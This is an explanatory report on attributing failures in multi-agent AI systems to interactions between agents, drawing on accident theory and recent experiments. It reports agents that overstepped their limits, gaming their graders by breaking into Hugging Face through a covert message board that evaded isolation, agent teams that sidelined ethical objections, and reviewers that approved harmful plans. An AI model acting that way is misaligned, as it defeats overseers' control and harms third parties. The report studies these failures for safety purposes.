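# Attributing failures of AI agent systems to interactions instead of single agents

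## How AI agents are connected, and what an interaction failure is

Failure attribution means finding out what caused a run to fail. Software engineers have always had to do this, but it has become harder with multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents pass work and information to one another. Such a system can cause harm because of how its agents are connected, even when each agent followed its instructions. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that most automated methods assume a single cause. They typically look for a decisive error, which is an action by one agent at one step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

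### Agents and how they fit together

An AI agent is a large language model plus software that lets the model act on things outside the conversation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a next step, acts through a tool such as a web search or a file editor, observes the result, and then plans again. A chatbot that answers a question once and stops does not run this loop.

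Because an agent runs in a loop, its next action depends on everything it has taken in so far. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this as α = π(h), where α is the action, π is the rule by which the language model picks it, and h is the agent's history (its task, its earlier actions and what it observed after each). One agent can therefore change what another does only by changing what enters the other's history.

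Developers combine agents in a few standard arrangements. In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order, each taking the previous agent's output as input. Pipelines are easy to inspect, but Qi and colleagues point out that a mistake at an early stage can spread to all the later ones.

In an orchestrator-worker hierarchy, a lead agent (the orchestrator) splits up the task, gives the parts to other agents (the workers) and assembles what they return. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses, and the company's coding tool, Claude Code, follows it. The arrangement's weakness is that workers do not talk to each other directly. If a worker reviewing a program's security finds a flaw that matters to another worker reviewing its architecture, the finding has to go through the orchestrator. Important details are often lost after several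 handoffs (points where one agent passes a task, with its context, to another).

Peer agents have no coordinator. They exchange information directly or through a common store, where they write their findings and read each other's. No single agent's failure halts the group, but the group's behaviour depends on exchanges that nobody planned individually. Many systems mix these arrangements.

Use of such systems is still uneven. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen any deliberately connect different agents across several business functions, although different employees' agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. By contrast, Anthropic described in November 2026 a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

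### What a trace records

Investigators of a failed run start with the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. A full trace also includes the intermediate reasoning each model wrote down. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines a common format for recording agent calls in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

Qi and colleagues define the record as a chronological list of pairs, each giving the active agent and the action it took. This format shows who did what and when, but each entry covers only one agent. A fact about two agents together, such as that one reads a file the other writes to, has no entry of its own, so an investigator has to work it out by comparing entries. If the developers logged only the messages, even that comparison may be impossible.

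### Three kinds of coupling

Coupling is any channel through which one agent's behaviour affects another's. There are three kinds of channel, and each shows up differently in a trace.

**Messages** are the most visible connection between agents. Reid and colleagues give the invented example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, accurately, but without a departure airport or a cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, which are those for an executive at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The failure came from both the details missing from the message and the way the booking agent was set up to fill them in.

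**Shared files or memory** connect agents even if they never communicate directly. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on one codebase at the same time and produced a 100,000-line compiler. Each agent's changes altered the code the others saw when they next opened it.

The same channel can spread a mistake. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues recount, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Asked to look the list up, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Agents that later came across the file acted as if the list were real, without needing any further message about it. The four searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Shared stores can also produce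 loops, in which one agent writes a finding, another writes a follow-up and the first responds to that. Anthropic warns that such exchanges can use up computing budget indefinitely unless developers build in a rule for stopping.

**A shared environment** connects agents through the world they act on. *Worse Together* (2026) studies agents that serve different users whose requests compete for the same resources, so what one agent takes is unavailable to the next. Markets connect agents in a similar way. The best-known example, which involves no language model, is from 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011)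 gives the two pricing rules. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of the competitor's, and the competitor's software set its price at 127% of the first seller's. Each time both programs had updated, both prices were about 27% higher. The price reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed. The programs affected each other only through public prices, without exchanging messages or sharing a private file.

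### Interaction failures and what resembles them

An interaction failure is harm caused by how agents are connected, when each agent stayed within its specification, meaning the instructions and limits its developers gave it. The two pricing programs, for example, each followed their rule. The idea is older than AI agents. Normal accident theory, from the sociology of industrial disasters, traced accidents to several failures, often small ones, that interact in ways nobody expected. Later safety researchers described accidents in which every component worked as designed.

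Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warn that researchers can easily mistake any failure in such a system for an interaction failure. They propose a counterfactual test, in which the investigator removes the relation between the agents, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the harm persists, shrinks or disappears.

Harm that persists largely unchanged suggests that one agent made an error and the others only passed it on. Such errors are common. Reid and colleagues report a study by Barrak of systems in which one agent plans, another executes and a third criticises. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. When the plan is flawed, the planner is at fault even though the damage appears later.

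If the harm shrinks but does not vanish, the connection amplified an error that was already there. The contact list in the AI Village fits this description. Alone, o3 might have wasted some of its own time on a list that did not exist. Because of the shared file, each of the four agents spent more than eight hours searching for it. Kim and colleagues measured amplification across 260 configurations of agents and tasks. Errors grew 17.2-fold in systems of independent agents and 4.4-fold in systems where a central agent checked the work. The independent agents did not communicate, and the system only pooled their outputs, so the 17.2-fold figure reflects the absence of checking more than errors spreading between agents.

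Harm that disappears altogether came only from the combination of agents, and only this kind of harm is an interaction failure in the strict sense. The book's price is a clear example. A seller who slightly undercuts a competitor with a fixed price causes no spiral, and neither does one who charges 27% more than such a competitor. In the AI Village, an agent did make an error, so a finding about the shared file would have to be added to the finding about o3, not replace it.

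Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the removal test does not work for harms that consist in a relation between agents, such as collusion. Removing the relation leaves nothing to measure, so the comparison has to keep it and vary something else.

The word "specification" raises a harder difficulty. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose a balance. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents running on the same model as the manager. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught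 was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

Since the model was the same on both sides of each comparison, the difference came from the arrangement. Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned tasks even when they saw harmful results that they would have tried to fix if they were working alone. Whether this counts as an interaction failure depends on how one defines each agent's specification. If it covers only the assigned module, the coders who kept to their modules complied with it. If it also includes the general duty to avoid harm that developers try to train into their models, some of the coders violated it and are partly at fault. An investigator has to decide which specification applies before calling this an interaction failure, and the trace alone doesn't provide enough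 information to decide.

### The ordering example

A small invented example avoids this ambiguity because it states both specifications in full. Each week, a shop sells 100 units of a perishable product, then discards whatever is left. Two agents handle the ordering.

The forecasting agent treats last week's figure in the shop's order record as demand and sends it to the purchasing agent. This rule is correct when the shop's orders match its sales. The purchasing agent orders 10% more than the forecast, as instructed, so that the shop does not run out, and then enters the order in the record. The forecasting agent therefore affects the purchasing agent through a message, and the purchasing agent affects the forecasting agent through the shared record.

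The record starts at 100. In whole units, the first five weeks run as follows:

| Week | Forecast | Order | Sold | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 100 | 21 |
| 3 | 121 | 133 | 100 | 33 |
| 4 | 133 | 146 | 100 | 46 |
| 5 | 146 | 161 | 100 | 61 |

Harm means the shop discards more than 50 units in any of ten weeks. It first occurs in week 5, and orders keep rising after that.

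To test what difference an agent made, an investigator puts a baseline behaviour, a reference way of acting, in its place. For the forecasting agent the baseline is to read the sales recorded at the till. For the purchasing agent it is to order the forecast with no margin. There are four possible combinations:

| Forecasting agent reads | Purchasing agent adds | Weekly orders | Harm within ten weeks |
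|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | 10% | 110, 121, 133, 146, 161, rising | Yes, from week 5 |
| Till sales | 10% | 110 every week | No |
| Order record | Nothing | 100 every week | No |
| Till sales | Nothing | 100 every week | No |

Only the original pair does harm. Later sections analyse this case by different methods.

The example simplifies real ordering, but agents built on language models show related behaviour. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had such agents play the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks. Even when customer demand was identical, the agents' orders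 differed from run to run, and these differences were larger closer to the factory. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise found that orders swung more widely further up a simulated chain, although less than they do with human players.

Such systems can still order well. In their best configuration, Long and colleagues' agents cut total costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. The researchers were concerned that agents with low average costs could still produce occasional runs with very high ones.

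## Accidents in which no component failed

In the ordering example, neither agent malfunctions, yet the shop discards more stock every week. Sociologists and engineers were debating accidents like this long before language model agents existed. The debate started with Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them.

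### Perrow's theory

Perrow's leading case was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed, because its light on the control panel showed only that it had received the command to close. Another instrument made them think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped.

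None of these faults was remarkable by itself, but the operators could not work out in time how the faults combined. Perrow called this a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that the accident follows from the system's design, not that it happens often.

Perrow traced the risk to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. In a linear system, by contrast, such as an assembly line, a breakdown affects the next station and everybody can see why. Tight coupling means that each part depends so closely on others that a change in one quickly changes the rest, which leaves operators little time to diagnose a problem that complexity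 has hidden.

Perrow placed whole industries on a chart with these properties as its axes. A few of the entries show the idea:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities, research firms, mining |

Perrow doubted that better management could make systems safe if they were both complex and tightly coupled. People running a complex system need freedom to improvise, while a tightly coupled system needs central control and fixed procedures, and an organisation cannot easily have both. Safety devices don't solve the problem either, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and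 part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if their accidents would be catastrophic.

### The objections

Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts answered Perrow with counterexamples. They studied aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and other organisations that did dangerous work for years with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They credited this record to habits such as paying close attention to small problems and letting front-line staff make decisions in a crisis. A retrospective quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* describes them as complex systems that worked under time pressure and, in the best cases, were nearly free of error. If that is right, good habits can overcome the properties that worried Perrow.

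In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) dispute the description of air traffic control and aircraft carriers as tightly coupled. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design. Engineers divided the airspace into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. On this reading, these organisations are safe because they lack the properties Perrow considers dangerous, which supports his argument.

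If analysts may reclassify any safe system as loosely coupled, as that defence allows, no accident record can count against the theory. Perrow admitted in a footnote that the chart might partly reflect how often each industry had accidents, not an independent look at its design. Without such reclassification, the chart fits the accident record poorly. Nobody has ever accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon, commercial aircraft rarely crash, and mining, which Perrow placed low on the chart, has historically been very dangerous. Leveson and colleagues give two reasons for the poor fit. The chart considers how likely an accident is but ignores what hazard is present, and it treats every system in an industry as if it had the same design. They would measure complexity and coupling from the design of each system, which would at least make the theory testable.

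Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises the most important objection for failure attribution, which concerns the word "failure". She argues that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers confused reliability with safety, when a system can have either without the other. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses.

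The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows how an accident can happen without a component failure. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief spurious signals, as expected. Following its requirements, the software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines, and the craft crashed. According to Leveson and colleagues, the legs, the software and the engines all performed as specified. The designers had not accounted for how unfolding the legs would affect the engine control.

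Leveson's account describes interaction failures better than Perrow's does. Perrow counted faults in design and procedures as failures, alongside broken equipment and operator mistakes, so a defender of Perrow can argue that the lander did contain a failure. But with so broad a definition, an investigator who knows there was a failure still doesn't know which part to repair. The lander would have crashed even with new legs and a fresh copy of the software. Leveson's account became the basis of STAMP, an accident model explained in the section on control structures.

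In both the ordering example and the lander, one component follows its instructions and, as a result, misinterprets what another produces in normal operation. But the ordering example is neither complex nor tightly coupled, since it has only two agents in a simple loop and the harm takes five weeks to appear. Perrow's two properties make an interaction failure harder to foresee and to stop, but such a failure can occur without them.

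### Complexity and slack in agent systems

The position of AI agent systems on Perrow's chart varies because their coupling depends on their design. Several common features tend to make them more complex, however. Developers cannot list the effects of a message in advance, because an agent's response depends on its whole history. Agents can also create channels that nobody planned, such as the empty contact file in the AI Village.

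Reviewing agents are a less obvious source of trouble. Having one agent check another's work is a form of redundancy, which protects a system only if the two parts fail independently. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal as a backup, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second, and having a backup had made managers more willing to launch in the cold. Agents that run on the same model may share blind spots, so their failures may not be independent either. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run, an agent approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had built a more balanced algorithm itself.

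Agents' speed makes the systems they form more tightly coupled. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. An agent can also act before another agent's message reaches it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen had personal assistant agents handle a group food order or booking together, while one user made a specific request, such as to order only a side dish. The other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, unless that agent already had it from its own user. Yet the request was in the ordering agent's context in only 47–67% of cases when it placed the order. When the request was missing, the final order was much less likely to honour it.

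The researchers then reran failed episodes with a pause that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns honoured the request, against 45.5% of reruns without the pause. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. This is strong evidence about coupling, because the pause changed when information arrived without changing the agents or the task. It also shows that adding slack can require only a small change.

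Other kinds of slack have limits. Developers can return a codebase to an earlier version, but they cannot always undo a purchase or recall an email. Human approval helps only if the approver sees the relevant part of the system. A manager who approves the shop's order each week would see a figure 10% above the forecast, as the instructions require. The manager would have to compare orders with sales at the till to spot the problem.

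An emergency stop needs similar care. Leveson and colleagues note that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, which works because there is usually plenty of empty sky. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may come too close to a plane taking off from another runway. AI agents can also do harm by stopping. In the clinic environment of *Worse Together*, the software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. In some teams running on GPT-5.6-terra, this left calls from at least 63 urgent patients unanswered, and none of the 63 got an appointment in time.

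### Groups compared with single agents

Two sets of experiments test whether a group of agents behaves worse than a single agent running on the same model. Shen and colleagues used 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Ten were consulting jobs based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. One, from a discriminatory lending case, was to suggest how a regional bank could increase its profits. Agents in roles such as cost analyst or web-search intern exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and simulated the whole discussion itself. The other two tasks were software projects, including a version of the sepsis program described in the previous section.

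With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups generally did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and single agents averaged 2.92 points more than groups. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing more jobs, since a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for groups on a scale from 0 to 1.

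The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. When another agent raised concerns by email, they ignored that agent and later left it out of their messages. An agent working alone could see the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of exchanging messages, even though the single agent and the group used the same model. The group also divided up the task, had assigned roles and used much more computation. Testing a group with the same roles but no email would have helped to separate these effects. Some agents may also have violated their own specifications, as with the sepsis teams in the previous section.

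The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the groups' ethics penalty on the 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. It did not shrink on the other software task, a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting misinformation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. The paper's original title said that AI organisations "are" more effective but less aligned, and the revised "can be" fits these results better. But Srinivasan and colleagues found a 59-point gap with a newer model, Mythos Preview, on their version of the sepsis task, and linked it to diffusion of responsibility.

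*Worse Together* compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Agents could send messages in some teams but not in others, which are called silent teams. The researchers tested 77 scenarios across four environments and, by default, ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best achievable:

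| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

In larger teams, often no agent did the work. As teams whose agents could message each other grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

The gap between coordinator and team is a poor measure of interaction alone, because it also reflects missing information and different goals. The coordinator reads every request in one context and works for all the users, whereas each team agent starts with one request and works for one person. In the clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, missing information mattered a lot for some models. GPT-5.6-sol's teams successfully booked 92.8% of urgent patients when each patient gave all the facts in one call, close to the coordinator's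 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams booked 56.9% and the coordinator 92.6%.

Comparing teams that could send messages with silent teams comes closer to the removal test, because the users and the shared resource stay the same. Messages helped greatly with the computing budget, but in the clinic Opus 5's silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams that could send messages. Silent agents could still read shared patient notes, so this comparison measures only the effect of direct messages, not of all coupling between agents.

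The clinic also shows that a group's poor result can come largely from how each agent handles its own case. Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient on a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The coordinator had reached 84.3% without those instructions. Better instructions to each agent were enough to close the original gap with the coordinator, though an investigator who saw only that gap might have blamed the connections between agents.

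Of the experiments here, the one in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) best isolates the effect of interaction. Each agent in a group of nine saw a number in its prompt and chose between services with limited capacity. In one condition all nine saw the same number, and in the other they saw different numbers. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same prompts, so only the grouping differed. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, yet the groups completed markedly different amounts of work, probably because agents with the same number tend to choose the same service and overcrowd it. Examining the agents one by one would reveal almost nothing, because the difference lies in how their choices coincide within a group.

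### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account by outside evaluators who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They wanted to trick the program they believed would score their work, and most joined the attack hoping to learn how that program worked.

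The agents clearly influenced one another. At first, about 20% of the agents active on the board took part in the attack. After one of them confirmed that it had found a way in, the share rose to over 90% within hours. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that others could learn from the results, which would have been pointless for an agent working alone. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise concludes that the board made the agents more capable. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but used the others' behaviour to justify continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

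However, many of the agents broke the rules individually, so this was not strictly an interaction failure. Their instructions allowed only one specified route to a solution, and they often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. METR describes one agent that declined to take part for ethical reasons, and found none that tried to alert a human.

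The investigation also does not measure how much the board added, because it had no comparison group of isolated agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR analyzed only those that used the board, so its analysis cannot show how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and it warns that they made mistakes. Nobody has run the removal test, but it would probably show amplification, with some cheating remaining and a smaller, less capable attack.

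One part of the incident does resemble the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The agents communicated through an internal store of software packages that they all had permission to use. OpenAI's experiment depended on the agents being isolated from each other but, as METR understands it, the store's developers never designed it to keep users apart or stop them from communicating. Agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages, so this first channel did not require the store to malfunction.

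## Why naming one agent or one step cannot describe an interaction failure

Most automated attribution tools have to return one agent and one step as the cause of a failure. They could not name the package store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board, because it was not an agent and did not act at any particular step. The format of one agent and one step goes back to *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). That paper proposed automated failure attribution for multi-agent systems as a research problem and gave it its standard definition.

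### The definition of a decisive error

Zhang and colleagues assume that agents take turns, so that exactly one agent acts at each step. They write τ for a complete run and Z(τ) for its result, which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. A mistake is a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i took a wrong action at step t. To find out whether the mistake mattered, one replaces that action with a correct one and leaves every earlier step as it was. The result is a modified run, τ(i,t). An indicator, Δ, records whether the correction rescued the run:

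Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0.

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. A run can contain several, and they form the set C(τ) = {(i, t) : Δ(i,t) = 1}. Zhang and colleagues take the pair in this set with the smallest t as the cause of the failure.

The definition is unclear about what happens after the corrected step. According to the paper, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This could mean that the agents carry on as normal from the corrected step. *ReCast* (2026), a more recent attribution method, defines its target this way, with the system re-executing the run from the corrected action. But the phrase could also mean that every later action becomes correct too. In that case, any mistake is decisive if the task was still achievable when the agent made it, and the earliest decisive error is the first mistake in the run. Rerunning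 the system is then unnecessary, and the attribution depends entirely on someone's judgement of which actions were mistakes.

Either way, the rule picks the step from the earliest pair in a set. *ReCast* calls this step "unique by definition", but no such step exists if the set is empty.

### The Who&When dataset

Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a dataset for testing attribution methods that contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each to answer one question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, which produced 58 of the failures. The questions came from two public benchmarks for AI assistants. Logs from the automatically built systems have at most 10 steps, while Magentic-One's have up to 130.

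Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. Under their guidelines, they had to select the single agent directly responsible for each failure. If several agents had made mistakes, they were to choose the one with the most serious mistake, which may not be the earliest mistake, as the formal definition requires. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent.

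That last instruction covers interaction failures, in which every agent kept to its specification. Any such failure in the dataset is labeled with an agent's name, and the label looks the same as one for an ordinary error. Zhang and colleagues also tested three automated methods. In one of them, a model reads the whole log at once, and its prompt contains the same instruction.

The three experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed these until they all agreed, then checked each other's work. Discussion can correct a misreading of the log, but when two causes were both necessary, the log has no information that would single out one as the real cause. The published label shows only what the experts agreed on.

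The first results, obtained with GPT-4o, were poor. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2%. These figures are now largely out of date. By October 2026, the best published step accuracy was 52% on the automatically built systems and 28% on Magentic-One, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

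A method can agree more closely with the labels, and so score higher, without finding the causes of failures. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that researchers define causes by what would have happened otherwise but often assign them by reading transcripts. A reader of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it. Who&When Pro, a successor dataset, avoids this problem by replaying the start of a run and then injecting an error. Its 12,326 labels are therefore much better founded, but each still points to one step because each run receives one injected error.

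### Four structures that break the definition

The assumption of a single decisive error fails in different ways depending on how causes combine. The table shows what the definition returns for four of these combinations, first if the agents continue normally after the correction, then if all later actions become correct.

| Structure | Agents carry on normally | All later actions become correct |
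|---|---|---|
| Two causes, each necessary | The earlier cause | The earlier cause |
| Two causes, each sufficient | Nothing | The earlier cause |
| One missing action | The first chance to take it | The first chance to take it |
| A loop | Nothing | The first step |

The flight booking error in the first section has two necessary causes. The chatbot's message left out the departure airport, and the booking agent filled the gap with head office's usual settings. The contractor would have got the right ticket if the chatbot had included the airport or the booking agent had asked for it. Both actions belong to C(τ), and the rule selects the chatbot's because it came first. A developer who reads this result learns nothing about the booking agent's settings, which will cause the same trouble the next time a message leaves something out.

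Measuring each step's effect separately does not solve the problem, because the result depends on what the investigator holds fixed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) considers a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. If an investigator keeps one step wrong and varies the other, the varied step appears fully responsible. Doing this for both steps gives effects that add up to about 2, which counts the same harm twice. If the investigator lets the other step vary as well, both effects are near 0, even though the failure is the same.

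When each of several mistakes is sufficient to cause the failure, the opposite happens and C(τ) is empty. Suppose two agents each email the same confidential file to an outsider. Correcting either agent leaves the other's email, so the file still leaks and neither mistake is decisive. Both agents broke their instructions, so this is not an interaction failure, but it shows that an empty C(τ) does not mean nobody was at fault.

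Runs with several errors are common. In TRAIL, a dataset of annotated traces, Naagarajan and Streif found that 81.1% of 143 traces contained more than one marked error, with an average of about four. These counts do not show how the errors combined. Some may have been harmless, and others may have resulted from the first error. Finding out requires reruns, which the next section covers.

An omission is harder to locate because it is something that did not happen. Naagarajan and Streif studied omissions on τ-bench, a test in which one agent serves simulated airline or retail customers by changing records in a database. After each change, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required final state. In only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) did the agent make a change that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, it stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was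 still possible. These runs have no decisive step by their definition, so they labelled the point where the agent gave up as a convention.

This convention makes the labels easy to guess. Where omissions were common, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures with a step that replay could verify, the same rule did little better than chance. The share of verifiable failures ranged from 0% for one agent on airline tasks to 87.4% for another on telecom tasks, so 11.1% is not a general estimate.

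An omission is even harder to assign when there are several agents. If any of ten agents could have run a missing check on any of its turns, every one of those turns is a decisive error under the definition by Zhang and colleagues. The earliest-step rule then assigns the failure to whichever agent acted first. If two checks were missing, adding only one would not make the run succeed, so there could be no decisive error at all.

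### The loop in the ordering example

The ordering example shows most clearly why the definition fails for interaction failures. In that example, the shop first discards more than 50 units in week 5. Suppose an investigator corrects one agent in one week, either by having the forecasting agent read the till or by having the purchasing agent add no margin, and both agents then go back to their usual rules. The table gives the week in which the harm first occurs after each correction.

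| Week of the correction | Forecasting agent corrected | Purchasing agent corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
| 2 | Week 6 | Week 6 |
| 3 | Week 7 | Week 6 |
| 4 | Week 8 | Week 6 |
| 5 | Week 9 | Week 6 |

Correcting the forecasting agent in week 1 changes nothing, because the record and the till both show 100. Correcting it in a later week resets the order to 110, and orders then start climbing again. Correcting the purchasing agent keeps the order from rising for one week, which delays the harm by a week. Even a perfect order of 100 units in week 5 only postpones the harm to week 10, and corrections after week 5 come too late. No single correction keeps the shop below the limit for all ten weeks, so C(τ) is empty.

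The result also depends on how many weeks the investigator examines. If the investigator examined eight weeks instead of ten, correcting the forecasting agent in week 5 would count as a success, because the harm would not return until week 9. The set would then have exactly one member, and a tool would report that the forecasting agent made the decisive error in week 5, even though the agent did the same thing every week.

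If correcting an action also makes all later actions correct, the answer changes. Any correction in the first five weeks then prevents the harm, and the earliest possible one is to the forecasting agent's first forecast. That forecast was 100 units, exactly what the shop sold. If an accurate forecast does not count as a mistake, no other action does either, because every action in the run followed the instructions of the agent that took it.

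A tool can detect a loop and still have no way to report it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) prompts a model to check whether repeated cycles or data passed between agents caused the failure, but requires it to answer with one agent's name and one step number. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also has its model identify the "SINGLE critical step". If an agent repeats a flawed strategy, the model must choose the step where the strategy first appeared. In the ordering example, that would again be the accurate forecast in week 1.

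### Accepting several answers

Two datasets from 2026 address weaknesses in Who&When. The first, MP-Bench, drops the requirement that each failure have one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) collected 289 logs from 121 configurations of agents, built with the same two systems and benchmarks as Who&When. Three experts, hired after interviews and trial annotations, independently went through every log. They decided whether each step contributed to the failure and, if it did, explained why and described what the agent should have done. They did not have to pick a single culprit or agree with one another.

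The three experts seldom agreed. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked the remaining 56.1%. In et al. attribute this to the experts' different ideas about how the agents should have solved the task. For example, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code.

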